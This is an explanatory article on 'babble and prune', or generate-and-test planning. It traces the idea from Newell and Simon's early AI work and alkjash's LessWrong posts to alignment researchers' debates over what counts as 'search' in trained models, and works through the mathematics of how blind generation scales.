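# Babble and prune: planning modelled as generating candidates and filtering them

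## Where the idea of babble and prune comes from

Babble and prune is a model of planning and creative thought in which a planner produces many possible plans without much care, discards the bad ones, and repeats this until it finds one that is good enough. The name dates from January 2018, when the blogger alkjash used it to describe how people come up with things to say. The idea is much older, and in artificial intelligence (AI) it is called generate-and-test. More recently, it has appeared in arguments about AI safety, where some people think it describes how a machine "searches" for a plan.

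### The basic terms

Suppose a cook is planning dinner for six guests. One guest cannot eat nuts, and the oven holds one dish at a time. The cook writes down a dozen or so menus as they come to mind, without stopping to evaluate them, then reads back through the list and strikes out any that contain nuts, need a second oven, or would please nobody. If more than one menu survives, the cook picks one. If none does, the cook writes more, perhaps starting from whichever menu came closest.

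A *plan* is a set of steps meant to reach a goal, in this case what to cook and in what order. The *plan space* is the set of all plans that anyone could write down for the problem. A cook who knows 20 starters, 30 main courses and 15 desserts has a plan space of 20 × 30 × 15 = 9,000 menus, without counting the different orders of cooking. Each of the dozen menus on the pad is a *candidate*, a possible solution to be judged. The *evaluator* is whatever judges the candidates. Here it is the cook, but it can also be a test, a proof checker or a scoring program. *Babble* is the step that generates candidates, and *prune* is the step that scores them and discards the poor ones.

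Habit, the season and a vague memory of the last dinner shaped which menus the cook thought of, so the dozen were not a random draw from the 9,000. A generator that used no information about which menus were likely to succeed would be doing *blind generation*, and it would propose many unsuitable menus, such as three heavy courses with nuts. Most disagreements about this model are about how far real planners depart from blind generation and whether what they do instead still counts as babbling.

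### Generate-and-test in early AI

In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for theorems in elementary symbolic logic. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) is their case study of the program, from which they wanted to learn how it is possible to solve difficult problems. Logic suits the testing half of generate-and-test very well, because each line of a proof either follows by the rules or it does not. A programmer could therefore do without a clever generator and have the machine write out every possible proof, starting with the smallest, until one ends in the right theorem. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure the British Museum algorithm.

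Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, estimated that the main exhaustive method they had devised would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. The estimate is rough, but the gap is so wide that its exact size hardly matters. They attributed the difference to *heuristics*, rules or estimates that steer a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success.

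Their experiments show what steered the program's search. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and asked it to prove the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in under a minute each. Theorem 2.12, one of the later ones, took around ten seconds. Newell and colleagues then erased the stored theorems and set Theorem 2.12 again, and the program failed. After they restored one earlier theorem, 2.03, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. The standard for a valid proof was the same in all three runs, but the program had different theorems from which to build candidates.

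Newell and Simon went on to define a problem in terms of generating and testing. On their account, stating a problem means specifying a test that any solution must pass and a generator of possible solutions. Solving it means generating something that passes. One part can be much harder to supply than the other. In chess, for example, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

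Newell and Simon's favourite illustration came from school algebra, with equations such as 7x + 3 = 2x + 18. One generator produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the test substitutes each into the equation. This method finds the answer, 3, on the third try, but it would never find an answer that was a fraction. Another generator removes the differences between the equation and the form "x = a number". It subtracts 2x from both sides, then 3, then divides by 5, and reaches the same answer without trying any wrong ones. Newell and Simon counted both as search. They concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence, because an intelligent system builds knowledge into the generator so that it never produces most of the hopeless candidates.

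The people who put generate-and-test at the centre of AI did not think that good problem-solvers try everything. They saw trying everything as the limiting case, in which the generator uses no knowledge of the problem.

Researchers connected generating and filtering candidates with creativity decades before 2018. Newell and Simon (1959) wrote about it in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a report for the RAND Corporation, and a year later the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought depends on blind variation followed by selective retention.

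### alkjash's posts

*Babble* appeared on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, on 10 January 2018. LessWrong's *Babble and Prune* page lists two sequels by alkjash, *More Babble* and *Prune*, both dated 12 January.

The first post starts with how a writer composes a sentence. To find the next word, alkjash suggests, the mind generates words at random, subject to a weak, local filter: the word should be the right part of speech, belong to roughly the right topic and fit the context. The writer then applies a strong, global filter, checking whether the whole thought reads smoothly with that word in place and whether they believe the sentence. When a word passes, the writer moves on to the next gap. The candidates are therefore single words rather than whole essays, and the writer filters after each one.

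alkjash calls the model simplistic and offers it on the strength of self-examination, while owning up to a fondness for randomised algorithms, which are procedures that make some of their choices by chance. That is thin evidence for a general theory of thought. It is one person's report of how thinking feels, from someone who was already disposed to see chance at work in it.

The post offers one piece of outside support, an analogy with infants. alkjash writes that babies can at first produce all the phonemes (the distinct speech sounds) of every human language. They slowly drop the useless ones, guided by the sounds their parents make and respond to, until what remains drifts into proto-words. alkjash appeals to research on language development in general and names no study. In the usual textbook account, young infants can tell apart speech sounds from many languages, but they babble only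 a fairly small set of sounds. That difference matters for the analogy, because it suggests that infants may well prune but do not begin by generating every sound. alkjash also reasons that evolution, being conservative, probably reused the procedure for other kinds of learning. This is a guess, and the infant case could not establish it even if the post had the facts right.

*Babble* ends with a half-joking reason to expect this division of labour to work, taken from the theory of computation. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, P is the class it can solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. alkjash presents NP as a god who decrees that humans will always be much better at verifying wisdom than at producing it. If that is right, a thinker can be careless when producing ideas, because the checking will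 catch the mistakes.

alkjash's main point is that the two phases are separate and that a person can improve each one independently. A stricter filter raises the quality of what gets through. The generator can improve in two ways, which somewhat conflict. Sharpening the generator's weak filter makes good candidates more likely, while removing systematic biases lets it cover more of the relevant ideas, including the odd ones. On this view, writing rhymed verse trains the generator because metre and rhyme replace the writer's usual complicated standards with simple rules that the writer has no stake in. In reading, by contrast, other people supply the babble and the reader only has to prune.

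The problem alkjash diagnoses most often is a filter that is much better than the generator. Everything that comes to mind sounds embarrassing or empty, so the person says nothing, or thinks of a witty reply ten minutes after the conversation has moved on. People who read and listen far more than they write or speak are most likely to have this problem, because they have trained the filter and neglected the generator. The remedy is to relax the filter for a while and accept platitudes until the generator catches up.

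In the second post, each babble tends to be a variation on the one before, so alkjash pictures babbling as a random walk through a network of associated words and ideas, with occasional jumps to a new starting point. For example, a Scrabble player who sees an open M on the board tries one string after another beginning with M, finds MARK, sets it aside, and starts again from an open A somewhere else.

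The third post, *Prune* (alkjash, 2018), argues that the filter has too many layers. It describes half-formed thoughts passing through a series of gates. The first gate decides which thoughts become conscious, the second which of those a person speaks aloud, and the third which get written down. When 99% of the material fails at the first gate, the later gates have little to filter, however good they are. Relaxing all the gates at once is too hard, so alkjash recommends relaxing them in order. He also recommends shortening the distance between them, for instance by mouthing one's thoughts when alone, so that speaking them only requires adding volume.

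### From writing advice to machine planning

None of this is about planning, and machines appear in it only for comparison. *Babble and Prune*, the mock-mythological introduction to the collected posts, casts the reader as a hero who must balance two warring gods to "maximize your creative output". The idea's spread from there to arguments about AI can be traced only in part, but it starts in the comments under *Babble*.

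alkjash had taken the idea from algorithms to begin with, and some readers carried it straight back. One compared the two phases to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to fake images and the other learns to spot the fakes. The comparison even reproduces alkjash's fault, because a spotter that catches every fake gives the faker nothing to learn from. Another reader found that fit forced and proposed two better ones. The first was a chatbot from the research institute MILA, in which several models each proposed a reply and a separate policy selected one to send. The second was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in which one network proposes moves and a tree search evaluates them. Both of these are machines choosing what to do next, which is a good deal nearer to planning than finding the right word is.

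A third commenter agreed that most human thinking amounts to babble and prune, called it "a pretty lame algorithm", and described it as the baseline that better methods have to beat. This commenter used the phrase to mean a way of solving problems, no longer as encouragement to loosen up.

The phrase kept its creative sense. Most of the LessWrong posts under this heading are about having ideas. In a series of "babble challenges" in autumn 2020, readers were asked to list fifty ways to send something to the moon, fifty ways to escape a locked room and, in the last challenge, a hundred ways to light a candle. No title on the list marks when people began using the phrase for machine planning, and the change was probably gradual.

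The version of the model that people later applied to machines differs from alkjash's original. In the original, the candidates were single words, each growing out of the last, and even the babble phase had a weak filter. In the later version, the candidates are complete plans, and the generator lacks most of what made its output sensible. The later version is much easier to dismiss as a description of anything intelligent.

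By 2022 that version was causing people to misunderstand one another. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes how this came to light. John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Wentworth had been discussing "search" in connection with a strategy for inner alignment, which concerns the goals that a model actually acquires in training, and the listeners turned out to understand the word in radically different ways. Several who were pessimistic about the strategy had in mind some variant of babble and prune. Wentworth agrees with them that this procedure is usually very inefficient, and they inferred that training would probably not produce models that use it. One strategy Wentworth mentions is to give a model's search process a new target, which cannot work if the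 model does not search.

Wentworth answered that people mostly plan using constraints and subproblems, and that "search" should cover this too. His evidence of what others believed is his own account of some conversations, with no count of how many listeners held each view. The comments on the post are mixed. Nathan Helm-Burger was surprised that anyone pictured only babble and prune. TurnTrout suggested saying "planning" instead, arguing that "search" has the wrong connotations.

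The clearest case on record is Ivan Vendrov, who had written a post arguing that training does not select for search inside a model. The post described search as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". In the comments, Vendrov still rejected part of Wentworth's argument, but the point that a search can generate its own heuristics had moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting that kind of search to emerge in trained models. Vendrov added the point to the caveats on the earlier post.

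## The classic procedure, its assumptions, and how it differs from other kinds of search

When people picture a machine planning by babble and prune, they usually have something like this loop in mind:

1. Generate a batch of *n* complete candidates.
2. Give each candidate a score.
3. Keep the best few and discard the rest.
4. If the top candidate scores above a set threshold, stop and return it.
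5. Otherwise, use the survivors to focus the next batch, and go back to step 1.

A one-round version runs the first three steps once and returns the top candidate. Writers differ over whether the loop is part of the idea. LessWrong defines babble and prune as a two-step process. Wentworth describes planners who babble, prune and "hopefully iterate". *Searching for Searching for Search* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) includes the loop and uses the best options from one round to focus the generation of the next.

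In one round, the result cannot be better than the best candidate in the batch, so it is limited by the generator and the size of the batch. The loop can reach plans that the generator would almost never have produced at the outset, but only if near misses score higher than hopeless candidates and good plans resemble near misses. For example, a cook whose best menu fails only on the dessert can keep the rest and vary the dessert. Someone guessing a password learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, so ten rounds of a hundred guesses are no better than one round of a thousand.

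A threshold lets the cook judge each menu on its own, because the menu only has to be good enough. Recognising the best menu requires comparing it with all the others. Bennett and Dietterich ran into this difficulty in the mid-1980s, in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, when they tried to write the simplest possible generate-and-test program for each kind of problem. They did so easily for problems that ask for any one solution, but not for problems that ask for the best one. Their workaround was a generator that passes the test a proposed winner together with the full set of rivals.

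### What the procedure assumes

Bennett and Dietterich call their simplest program, one generator connected to one test, naive generate-and-test. Each candidate the generator produces is a possible complete solution. The generator contains only the knowledge needed to produce candidates, and the test only the knowledge needed to recognise a solution. Their model case is a person opening a well-designed combination safe, where the person is the generator and the safe is the test.

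The safe is a useful standard of comparison because it fits the model's assumptions so well. One assumption is that candidates are whole plans, and nobody can test half a combination on a safe. Most AI programs work differently. Bennett and Dietterich give the example of a game-playing program, which picks promising moves from the current position instead of generating entire games and then checking whether it won. Judging only whole plans is wasteful when a plan's faults are local. If the cook rejects a menu because the starter contains nuts, a good main course is rejected too. alkjash's writer avoids some of this waste by filtering after every word.

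The generator also contains little information about the goal. A person trying combinations in order would try the same ones on any safe of that make. This slows the search, but it has a benefit that critics of the model tend to overlook. As Bennett and Dietterich note, a program that proposes whole numbers as answers to one equation will do the same for another equation if someone swaps the test. The program is *retargetable*, meaning that it can be given a different goal. Building knowledge of the first equation into the generator makes the program faster but ties it to that equation.

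A generator can be systematic even if it knows little about the goal. According to the University of New South Wales course notes *Generate and Test*, it should work systematically so that it either finds a solution or establishes that there is none, although some randomised algorithms are an exception. Bennett and Dietterich's generator draws candidates at random and may repeat them. Opening a safe with 10,000 possible combinations takes about 5,000 tries on average if no combination is repeated, and 10,000 if each try is drawn at random from the full set.

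Evaluation has to be quick and reliable. Trying a combination on a safe takes a few seconds, and the safe never opens for the wrong one. A dinner menu is harder to evaluate because the only conclusive test is to serve it, so the cook has to guess what the guests will like. When good plans are rare, even a small error rate in the evaluator can mean that most of the plans that pass are bad. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is good, and that the evaluator passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, the one good plan passes along with about 100 bad ones, so a plan that passes has only about a 1% chance of being good. Generating more candidates doesn't improve those odds.

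The evaluator returns a verdict or a score without explaining what went wrong, which can make the search much longer. Suppose the safe's lock has four dials, each numbered 0 to 9. If the lock only opens or stays shut, finding the code can take 10,000 tries. If a fault makes it click once for each correct dial, without revealing which dials those are, a burglar can turn one dial at a time, keep any change that adds a click and reverse any that loses one. This takes at most 37 tries, one to start with and up to nine more for each dial. If the burglar can feel which dials are correct, ten tries are enough, because trying 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 reveals every digit and the tenth try opens the safe. The number of possible codes is the same in all three cases, and only the feedback differs. The classic procedure covers the first two cases, where the feedback is a verdict or a count of clicks.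 In the third, the burglar is diagnosing and repairing a single plan rather than generating many and discarding most.

Good plans also have to be common enough to appear among the candidates. Suppose that 900 of the cook's 9,000 menus are good enough. A dozen menus drawn at random will then include at least one good one about 72% of the time. If only nine of the 9,000 are good enough, the figure falls to about 1%.

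Real planners usually violate most of these assumptions, and this helps them only because most problems have some pattern. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon imagined a problem whose solutions are scattered entirely at random among the possibilities. No generator could then do better than random search, and no problem-solver could show more intelligence than any other, although one might be luckier. Intelligence can help only if three conditions hold, all of which safe makers try to prevent: the space has some order, the planner can detect it, and the generator behaves differently depending on what the planner detects.

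### Moving the test into the generator

When there is a pattern to which candidates pass the test, a planner can build it into the generator, so that every candidate already passes part of the test. Bennett and Dietterich call this *test incorporation*. For example, a cook who has stopped thinking of dishes with nuts no longer needs to check for nuts. In some problems, a programmer can move the whole test into the generator, which then produces only solutions.

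Bennett and Dietterich asked whether every method in AI could be derived from naive generate-and-test by a series of such moves. They concentrated on the general-purpose search methods of the time and found that nearly all of them could. The exception was hill climbing, which takes any step that improves the current candidate and stops when no step does. It reliably finds the best solution only if the scores have a single peak and no flat stretches. Whether they do depends on both the generator's steps and the test's scores, so a programmer cannot discover it by inspecting the test alone and moving part of it into the generator. Someone has to reformulate the problem first.

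Even so, most of the derivations succeeded, which helps explain why people find it so hard to say where babble and prune ends. A programmer can start with the burglar at the safe and improve the generator a little at a time until the program never tries a wrong answer, and no single change marks the point where babbling stopped.

### Five hard cases

Natural selection fits the loop well. Each organism is a complete candidate, mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and the survivors are the starting point for the next generation. But it has no stopping threshold, and evaluation is slow, since it can take a lifetime. The standard also shifts, because a trait that helps against one set of rivals may not help against another.

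Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a single candidate. At each step it calculates the slope of the error with respect to every adjustable number in the candidate, then changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the error is (*x* − 3)² and the candidate starts at *x* = 0. The slope there is −6, so the error falls as *x* rises. With a step of a quarter of the slope, *x* moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, closing half of the remaining distance each time. Each step in this example produces a complete candidate that is better than the last, but the method does not generate a batch of candidates and filter them. The slope also shows how to change every number in the candidate, even if there are a billion of them, which the classic evaluator does not.

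Binary search prunes candidates without first generating them. To find a number between 1 and 1,000, a player asks whether it is above 500, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Because the numbers are in order, each answer rules out about half of those remaining. Ten questions are always enough, since ten halvings reduce 1,024 possibilities to one.

Hudson compares babble and prune with binary search and with stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples of the data, and finds that they have little in common. Babble and prune starts with a random set of options, gradient descent starts with one, and binary search starts with all of them. The three methods also keep different sets of options as they run and update them differently.

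A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off according to a fixed rule. It keeps a room at 20 degrees quite reliably without ever comparing possible courses of action.

Solving simultaneous equations by elimination, as taught in school, involves no candidates to discard, because every step is forced. Given *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4, a pupil adds the two equations to get 2*x* = 14, so *x* is 7 and *y* is 3. Newell and Simon described their own algebra example as a search tree with only one branch at each point, and admitted that it might seem an unusual or "even pathological" case of search. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, this is a search in which the generator has absorbed the whole test.

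### Selection and control

The thermostat differs from the other four in a way that Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to define by distinguishing *selection* from *control*. A selection process can call up any option in the space, get an evaluation of it and then try another, and only the option it finally returns counts. A controller follows a single path and cannot check how the other paths would have gone. Each of its actions counts and also changes which actions are available later. Demski's standard example of a controller is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only once.

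Babble and prune is a pure form of selection. A cook planning a menu can write down a terrible one without harm, because nobody has to eat it. Once cooking starts, the cook is doing control, tasting and adjusting the meal along the way, and can't undo a mistake such as burning the onions.

Selection and control are often nested. A chess program selects each move by trying out many moves on its internal model of the board, but it is a controller over the whole game, since it plays the game once and cannot take a move back. An engineer can also use selection to build a controller, for instance by simulating a hundred thermostat settings and installing the best. Demski therefore suspects that the two terms are better for classifying ways of analysing a system than for classifying the systems themselves.

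The distinction is also a matter of degree. Hudson points out that someone could describe a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". Conversely, Ivan Vendrov writes in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) that an infinitely efficient search "is just optimal control", because it never considers a worse action. Bennett and Dietterich had reached much the same limit by improving the generator until it made no mistakes.

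### What people mean by "search"

After readers objected to the post's use of the word "search", Vendrov added a note defining it as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. This is what Demski calls selection. The more candidates a process considers, the more "search-like" it is. Vendrov's central examples are gradient descent and A*, a route-finding method that extends partial routes using an estimate of the distance left. The thermostat is the central counterexample, and Vendrov thinks it would be "quite strange" to call elimination a search algorithm.

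Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* by its inputs and outputs. It takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the search produces the plan. Evaluating consequences still matters, but mainly as a way for an outside observer to judge whether the search worked, by looking at what the plan would bring about.

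Vendrov and Wentworth both call gradient descent search, but for almost opposite reasons. Vendrov calls it search because it evaluates candidates. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth replied that "approximately none of the algorithmic work" in gradient descent comes from evaluating the consequences of actions directly, since most of it comes from using the slopes. Wentworth calls enumerating actions and evaluating each one "brute force search", which is only one way to search.

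Vendrov and Wentworth disagree about how far skilled human problem-solving counts as search. Vendrov estimates that on realistic problems A* and gradient descent typically evaluate millions of candidates, while a human evaluates perhaps a few dozen and relies on abstractions and analogies for the rest. Vendrov calls this kind of reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth agrees that people put their effort there, but thinks this is what advanced search looks like. As a planner gets better at avoiding bad candidates, it searches less by Vendrov's measure, while by Wentworth's it searches just as much and does it better.

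When another commenter took Vendrov's definition of search to mean literally going through solutions one by one, Vendrov said it also covered anything that roughly behaves as if it were doing so, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. This makes the definition harder to apply, because looking inside a system and finding no list of candidates doesn't rule out search.

Wentworth's definition, by contrast, may include too much. One commenter on Vendrov's post complained that it covers lookup tables, which are stored lists of answers, and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes a short lookup table, but "fairly broad" is too vague to make clear whether the definition also excludes elimination, which works on every solvable set of linear equations and on nothing else.

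Oliver Sourbut pressed this point in a comment on Wentworth's post. The example was least squares, the standard way to fit a line to scattered data, which a computer can solve in one step by inverting a matrix. Sourbut regards the inversion as a powerful heuristic and would keep the word "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals against one another or against some standard. A person using the inversion might still be searching in this sense, but for a method rather than an answer. They recognise the type of problem, recall the method, judge that it will work, and apply it. They consider only one proposal, but they could have rejected it, for example if the problem had too many dimensions for the inversion to be practical.

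This is an attractive way to separate deliberation from mere calculation, and it matches how people talk about choosing an approach. However, an observer cannot tell from a single successful run whether someone is searching. Two people can do identical arithmetic on the same data, and on Sourbut's account only one of them is searching, because only that person would have stopped if the formula had been unsuitable.

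Definitions based on outward behaviour also have problems. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, consider describing an optimiser as anything that converges on a small set of target states. An image classifier fits this description because it reduces each of a huge variety of pictures, layer by layer, to a single label such as "cat". Yet it does not seem to be optimising in the sense that worries people who study the goals of trained models.

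Wentworth's account of babble and prune has shifted too. An earlier post about solving mazes presents it as a common version of heuristic search, in which people brainstorm at random and then use heuristics to pick out the promising ideas. The 2022 post deliberately contrasts it with A*, which is a textbook heuristic search. When TurnTrout suggested replacing "search" with "planning", Wentworth replied that "search" ought to bring A* and similar algorithms to mind, because they do not look like most people's idea of babble and prune.

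The two posts are consistent if they classify by different features. The maze post includes babble and prune because a heuristic decides which ideas survive. The later post focuses on whether the candidates are whole plans, and in A* they are partial routes. Vendrov classifies by the number of candidates, which puts A* back among the clearest cases of search. The same algorithm can therefore be an example of babbling or an alternative to it, depending on which assumption of the classic procedure a writer cares about.

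Hudson tried to get past the disagreement by breaking search into smaller operations and looking for what the different methods have in common. The list has ten, and Hudson does not claim that it is complete. The dinner makes them concrete:

| Substep | What happens | In planning the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | New options come in | Write down another menu |
| Eliminating | Options drop out | Strike out a menu with nuts |
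| Evaluating | Options get scores | Mark each menu out of ten |
| Comparing | Options get a ranking without scores | Prefer the fish menu to the lamb |
| Modifying | Options change | Swap one dessert for another |
| Merging | Fewer options replace several, using only properties they already had | Join one menu's starter to another's main course |
| Splitting | More options replace fewer, reversing a merge | Turn "a fish menu" into a trout menu and a cod menu |
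| Thinking | The options stay the same while the view of the problem changes | Realise that oven time matters more than cost |
| Rearranging | The same options get a new order or grouping | Sort the menus by cooking time |
| Selecting | Later steps deal with only some of the options | Carry on with the three best menus |

The classic procedure only needs to generate, evaluate, eliminate and select candidates. It also does some modifying if new candidates are variations on old ones, whereas gradient descent is nearly all modifying. Listing these operations makes disagreements more precise than using the word "search", but some processes can still be described in more than one way. Hudson notes that merging two options has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other, so an observer may be unable to tell which happened.

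The options can also be outcomes or intermediate points. A planner can consider possible outcomes and work backwards from an attractive one, or consider points in between, such as the narrow places in a maze. It can treat options singly or in groups. Hudson's final definition therefore covers any process that starts with some options for actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly makes new sets of options from the old ones, and ends by choosing a single action. Hudson believes that this captures everything people could reasonably call search, but also calls the definition "useless".

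Hudson means that the definition gives no practical guidance to someone trying to find out whether a neural network is searching. Babble and prune, gradient descent and binary search differ so much that any definition covering all three has to be loose. The alternative is to look for one specific kind of search, though a network might use another kind, or an approximation that matches no method people would recognise.

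## How the cost of blind generation grows

When a tenth of all menus were good enough, a dozen random ones gave the cook a 72% chance of finding a good one. The same calculation works whenever each candidate succeeds independently with a fixed probability *p*. One candidate fails with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. People who draw many answers from a language model and keep those that pass a check rely on the same formula.

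The planner needs *N* candidates on average. It always tries one, and with probability 1 − *p* that candidate fails and the planner has to start again. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The cook therefore needs ten menus on average.

A planner who wants to be fairly sure of success needs to allow for more than the average number of candidates. When *p* is small, stopping after 1/*p* candidates leaves about a 37% chance of having found nothing. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* candidates, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If only nine of the 9,000 menus are good enough, the cook needs 1,000 random menus on average and nearly 3,000 for a 95% chance of success.

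These figures assume that the candidates are independent. If the cook's dozen menus are all variations on roast chicken, they will tend to fail together, so writing out twelve helps less than the formula predicts.

### Plans with many parts

The number of candidates needed is proportional to how rare good plans are, and good plans quickly become rare as plans get longer. Suppose a plan has *d* features, all of which have to be right, and the generator gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the rest. Then a candidate is good with probability *p* = *q*ᵈ, and the average number of candidates needed is 1/*q*ᵈ.

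| Chance of getting each feature right | 10 features | 20 features | 40 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,000 | about 1 million | about 10¹² | about 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 68 | about 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

A computer that guesses each feature by coin flip and tests a million candidates per second needs about one second to get 20 features right, 13 days for 40 and more than 36,000 years for 60. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more features in the same time.

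The other two rows are just as relevant to real planners. A generator that gets each feature right nine times out of ten still faces exponential growth, and would need more than a billion candidates at 200 features. But at 40 features it needs only 68, which many planners could generate. Whether babbling is hopeless depends on *q* as well as *d*, and people who call it hopeless often have the top row in mind.

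*d* is also easy to overestimate. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) pointed out that multiplying the options for every part gives only an upper bound on the number of combinations. A chair's four legs would have 24 degrees of freedom if each moved freely in space, but they have only six because they move together. Every law or fixed relation among the parts of a plan similarly shrinks the space of possible plans.

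Ashby's chess example greatly overcounts the possibilities. It gives each side ten pieces with about six moves each, and multiplies these to get 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possibilities per turn. Two moves by each side then give 6⁴⁰ possibilities, which would take a machine checking a million a second about 400 million billion years. Multiplying would be right if a planner had to choose a move for every piece at once, but a chess player moves only one piece per turn, so the options add up to about 60. Four turns then give 60⁴, or about 13 million, possibilities, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds.

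### Checking the parts separately

The numbers of options also add, instead of multiplying, when the planner can check each part without the others. Suppose the burglar's lock has ten dials instead of four, each numbered 0 to 9, and each try takes a second. As with the four-dial lock, only the feedback differs between the following cases. If the burglar can't tell whether any dial is right until all ten are, there are 10¹⁰ settings to try, which would take more than 300 years. If the burglar can check the left five dials separately from the right five, each half has 10⁵ settings, so the lock takes at most 2 × 10⁵ tries, or a little over two days. If the burglar can check every dial alone, it takes at most 100 tries, or less than two minutes.

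The example goes back to Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which used a lock with ten dials and a hundred settings on each. A blind search takes about 50 billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at the right setting, the average falls to about 500. Ashby had already given the general rule. With *n* components and *k* options for each, a search takes up to *k*ⁿ trials if only whole combinations can be tested, and up to *kn* if the components can be tested one by one. For a thousand components with a hundred options each, testing them one by one takes up to 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second. Testing whole combinations takes up to 10²⁰⁰⁰ trials, which would still take 10¹⁹⁸⁸ seconds at a million trials every microsecond.

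If the parts are unequal, the largest one takes nearly all the tries. A burglar who can check three dials of a lock and then the other seven needs up to 1,000 tries for the first group and up to ten million for the second. Dividing a problem may therefore help very little if most of the difficulty is in one part.

Simon also gave a version in which parts have to survive long enough to be combined. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches from 1,000 parts, with a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption, so only about 44 attempts in a million succeed. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit Hora is working on. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora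 to finish a watch, but an exact calculation on the same assumptions gives roughly 2,000.

Simon argued that in problem solving, a partial result that a person can recognise as progress plays the role of Hora's stable units. He thought the safe example might exaggerate the savings, because it treats all arrangements as equally likely, and that the watch example understates them. In both examples the parts can be handled independently, but in other problems they can conflict. For example, a cook who picks the best starter, main course and dessert separately may end up with three dishes that all need the oven at the same time.

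### The best of many candidates

Many evaluators give a score instead of a pass or a fail, and a planner may want the best candidate available. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The share of candidates more than *x* standard deviations above average falls roughly as e^(−*x*²/2). The best of *n* candidates should score near the level that only one in *n* exceeds, and setting e^(−*x*²/2) equal to 1/*n* gives *x* = √(2 ln *n*).

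This formula has the right general shape but runs high. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways of working out the figure, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a better one for up to 100 million draws: (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴. The expected best scores are then:

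| Candidates | Standard deviations above average | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 99 |

The first ten candidates raise the score by 15 points, while going from a thousand to a million raises it by about 16. The best score also varies by chance. Grossmann calculates that the best of a thousand draws falls between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above average 95% of the time, which here means a score between 77 and 91.

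A better generator helps a great deal by comparison. If the cook learns enough to raise the average quality of the menus by one standard deviation, the best of ten menus will be about as good as the best of a hundred was before. For a cook who draws a thousand menus, the same improvement has about the same effect as drawing fifty times as many.

All this assumes that scores follow a bell curve. That is a reasonable guess when a score adds up many small, independent contributions, but some kinds of score have far more extreme values, and drawing more candidates then helps much more. If scores followed an exponential distribution, the best of a thousand would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million more than 13.

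Suppose a plan has 40 features, and a candidate gets each one right half the time. If the evaluation counts the features that are right, the average candidate scores 20, the best of a thousand scores about 30, and the best of a million scores 34 or 35. If the evaluation accepts only a plan with all 40 right, finding one takes about 10¹² candidates. Blind generation therefore needs far fewer candidates to produce a decent plan than a perfect one.

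### Bits of optimization

Candidate counts that range from ten to 10³⁰ are easier to compare as logarithms. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a logarithmic score, measured in bits. If a fraction *f* of all possible outcomes are at least as preferred as the one achieved, the score is log₂(1/*f*), the number of times the whole space has to be halved to get down to that fraction. The score is one bit when *f* is a half, about 10 when it is a thousandth, and about 20 when it is a millionth.

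Opening the ten-dial lock takes about 33 bits of information, and getting a single dial right takes 3.3. A blind generator needs twice as many candidates for every extra bit, because each bit halves the fraction of the space that is good enough. Simon had made the same connection in a footnote that drew on the chemist Homer Jacobson's estimates of how long evolution should take. He noted that the expected time to reach a state by chance grows exponentially with the information in it.

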